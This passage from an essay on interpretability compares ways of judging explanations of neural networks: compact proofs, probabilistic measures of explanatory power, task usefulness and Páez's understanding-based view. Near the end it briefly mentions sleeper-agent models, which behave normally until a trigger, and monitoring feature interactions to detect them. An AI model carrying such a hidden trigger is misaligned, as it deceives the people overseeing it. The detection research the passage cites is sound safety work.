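They trained 100 networks and turned both the coset explanation and their own into proofs. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0 percent for every network. Theirs gave at least 95 percent for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input, but 0 percent for roughly half. When they inspected those failures, they found that many of the networks didn't work the way they had explained.

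Compact proofs work especially well here because the checking program must return a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can't inflate the score. The guarantee also covers every input, so nobody has to choose which ones to test. Interventions had been less decisive. The 2024 team had used a series of interventions to support the coset explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the explanation could not fit.

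The what-if standard still ranks the coset explanation above no explanation at all, while compact proofs rank the two equally, because a researcher could guarantee 0 percent without any explanation. A reader who knows about the cosets can predict that a unit will respond alike to two rearrangements in the same coset. Wu and colleagues warn that a guarantee of 0 percent is not strong evidence against an explanation, because their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

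### Whether a short proof helps a reader

The last two rows of the earlier table describe proofs that use the same account of the network. The better one doubles the guarantee by putting a tighter limit on the sum of two quantities, which works because some parts of the network vary little. A reader learns almost nothing from this improvement, since someone who knows that the head attends to large numbers and copies them predicts the same outputs with either proof.

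A reader can also learn something that hardly affects a guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that the networks copy numbers below about 7 less reliably. All four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of sequences, so this makes almost no difference to overall accuracy, but a reader can use it to decide where to look for mistakes. Researchers could write a separate proof about those sequences, since the method works for any formally defined measure of performance. It is hard to see how to define one for most of what a language model does.

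Gross and colleagues report that their proofs provided some understanding, for example by showing that one path through the network barely depends on the last number, but they concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Wu and colleagues learned more from trying to write proofs, because their failed attempts showed that they didn't understand roughly half of their networks. Neither team tested whether other people could use the results.

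Researchers have since extended the method. Earlier explanations of networks that add numbers on a clock face had treated the middle layer as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that layer as a form of numerical integration, with a formal proof. Writing each proof by hand is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. The resulting guarantees have some value for a single layer but are still worthless for a whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit, so the researchers trained crosscoders that let one feature dominate. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the dominant feature at each unit preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction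 recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. Fewer interactions should also make an explanation easier for people to reason with, though the result doesn't establish that.

Some researchers measure an explanation's length directly, in bits, rather than the length of a proof. This standard can also ignore whether a reader understands the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think good explanations are compressions, but they point out that a zip file need not give anyone more understanding than the original. A standard based on length ranks a zipped table of a network's outputs above the plain table, because it is shorter and contains the same answers, even though a person looking up an answer by hand would prefer the plain table.

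### Measuring explanation by probability

An explanation often makes a fact less surprising. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, listed conditions that a measure of this effect should satisfy and argued that only one formula satisfies them. For a fact e and a hypothesis h, the explanatory power of h is

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] ÷ [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)].

The formula compares the hypothesis's probability when the fact holds with its probability when the fact doesn't. The result is 1 when the hypothesis guarantees the fact, 0 when the two are independent and −1 when the hypothesis rules the fact out. Among hypotheses about the same fact, the one that makes the fact most probable always scores highest.

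The measure does well on an ordinary example from *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power* (Roche and Sober, 2022). A trial finds that giving up fried food reduces heart disease by 10 percent. One model had predicted a reduction of 9 to 11 percent, and another had predicted 2 to 20 percent. The narrower model makes the actual result more probable and seems to explain it better. It also has more contrast precision, so both standards rank it higher.

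The formula can also separate "on when a is on" from "on when a and b are on", which tied when we counted correct answers. Suppose all eight inputs of the toy network are equally likely, and the fact to be explained is that the output is on. "a and b are on" is true for two of the five inputs that turn the output on and none of the three that leave it off, so it scores (2/5 − 0) ÷ (2/5 + 0) = 1. "a is on" is true for three of the five that turn it on and one of the three that leave it off, so it scores (3/5 − 1/3) ÷ (3/5 + 1/3), or about 0.29.

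If a lamp is connected to the network so that it lights exactly when the output is on, "the lamp is lit" also scores 1, well above "a is on". But smashing the lamp wouldn't turn the output off, so the lamp explains nothing about the output. The what-if standard ranks "a is on" higher because the output depends on a in the run where a and b are on and c is off.

Roche and Sober show that the problem affects a family of probabilistic measures. In their example, X causes Y and Y causes Z. The probability of Y is 45 percent. It rises to 47 percent if X is true and to 52 percent if Z is true. Schupbach and Sprenger's formula gives the cause X a score of about 0.03 and the effect Z a score of about 0.14, although Z doesn't explain Y.

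Schupbach and Sprenger avoid this result by applying their measure only to hypotheses that would explain the fact if they were true. Roche and Sober reply that a good measure should rank non-explanations below explanations without a special rule. For neural networks, researchers can at least apply the restriction, since they can intervene on a candidate to see whether the fact depends on it. But they are then using the what-if test to decide what counts as an explanation, and the measure only to rank the candidates that pass.

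Ranking genuine explanations is also a problem. "The output is on because h1 + h2 reached 1" already scores 1, so adding "because a and b were on" can't raise the score, even though it tells a reader which inputs mattered. Roche and Sober make the same point about a window that broke because a baseball hit it at 65 miles per hour. On the measures they criticise, adding that someone threw the ball never increases explanatory power.

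The formula can also give an explanation a higher score for leaving things out. Suppose one component of a language model makes "Austin" 90 percent likely, and a second reduces this to 70 percent. An explanation that mentions only the first component scores higher than one that mentions both. But a reader needs the fuller explanation to know that removing the second component would make "Austin" more likely.

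### Usefulness in a task

Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as finding a fault or controlling a behaviour. Success is often easy to measure, and an explanation gets no credit merely because a researcher finds it illuminating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness and cite a March 2025 post by Sam Marks on using practical applications to validate progress in interpretability. They note that researchers have tested sparse autoencoder features on tasks such as making a model forget information and building classifiers that still work when conditions change.

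Such tests need a comparison with simpler methods. Subtracting a simple baseline's performance has the same purpose as the first round of a prediction test. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and reported that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". This is a strong reason not to choose sparse autoencoders for steering, but it doesn't show that the descriptions of their features are false or uninformative.

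A task can also be too easy to separate two explanations. Suppose an engineer has to turn off the toy network's output in the run a=1, b=1, c=0. The explanation "on when a is on" is enough, since turning a off works, and the full rule is no better. The full rule still ranks higher by the what-if standard because it is right for three more inputs.

Engineers can also succeed with a wrong explanation, as the supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B suggests. If they only need to change the model's answers to sums, that explanation scores as well as a correct one would.

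Some tasks don't require anyone to understand the model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early findings that interactions between features could help detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until they meet a trigger. A program could monitor those interactions and raise an alarm without anyone knowing what they mean. A working alarm is valuable, but its success doesn't show how well the interactions explain the model to a person.

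### Replacing explanation with understanding

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez thinks that researchers should stop describing their goal as explanation and aim for understanding instead. He mainly argues against the claim by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that a network remains explainable however complex it becomes. He thinks this claim is trivial if an explanation is just whatever causes produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation has to be a true account that someone can give.

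He gives three reasons. Under the deductive-nomological model, an explanation needs general laws, but a list of weights describes only one particular object. The connection between the inputs and the weights is too tangled for people to understand. Nobody can check what happens in the hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well.

The point about laws is a good objection to the deductive-nomological model, but Woodward's account needs only a generalisation that holds under some changes. The argument about checking seems mistaken for anyone who has a copy of the network. Many sets of weights could have produced the same predictions, but a researcher can read the weights that actually produced them. The tangle is the difficulty that interpretability researchers are trying to overcome, and in a few cases, such as the curve circuit in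 InceptionV1, they have partly overcome it.

Páez's positive proposal is close to the what-if standard. Drawing on work by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, among others, he judges understanding by how successfully someone can use a system. He also drops the requirement that an account be strictly true. A simplified model that stands in for a network is always false in some respects, and Páez requires only that it be true enough.

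Páez's standard could rank explanations differently from the what-if standard when an account gets the outputs right but the mechanism wrong, like the false account of the toy network. If using the system means only supplying inputs and relying on outputs, Páez has no reason to prefer the true account. The what-if standard gives no reason either if it includes only questions about inputs and outputs, so the two standards disagree about which questions to include. Someone who adopts Páez's vocabulary can still keep all the tests of prediction and control.

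### Competitors and partial measures

Compact proofs and probabilistic measures are the main rivals to contrastive and counterfactual criteria, because both can rank explanations without considering what anyone could infer from them. Proofs tend to be too strict, and may give no credit for partial knowledge that is true and useful. Probabilistic measures tend to be too lenient, and can give full credit to something that tracks a behavior without explaining it, such as an indicator lamp that lights up whenever the behavior occurs.

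Unless a program does the job without a reader, task tests measure part of what the what-if standard covers, with nearly all the weight on the questions that one job raises. Most of the explanatory virtues also help a reader answer what-if questions correctly. The exceptions, prior probability and being hard to vary, are most useful when a researcher has too many inputs to test and must decide which untested explanation to trust.

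Competing standards can still be worth using together. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, a compact proof guarantees about 95 percent accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences, which no experiment with readers could do. An experiment with readers is still needed to find out whether an engineer can tell which sequences the network is likely to get wrong.
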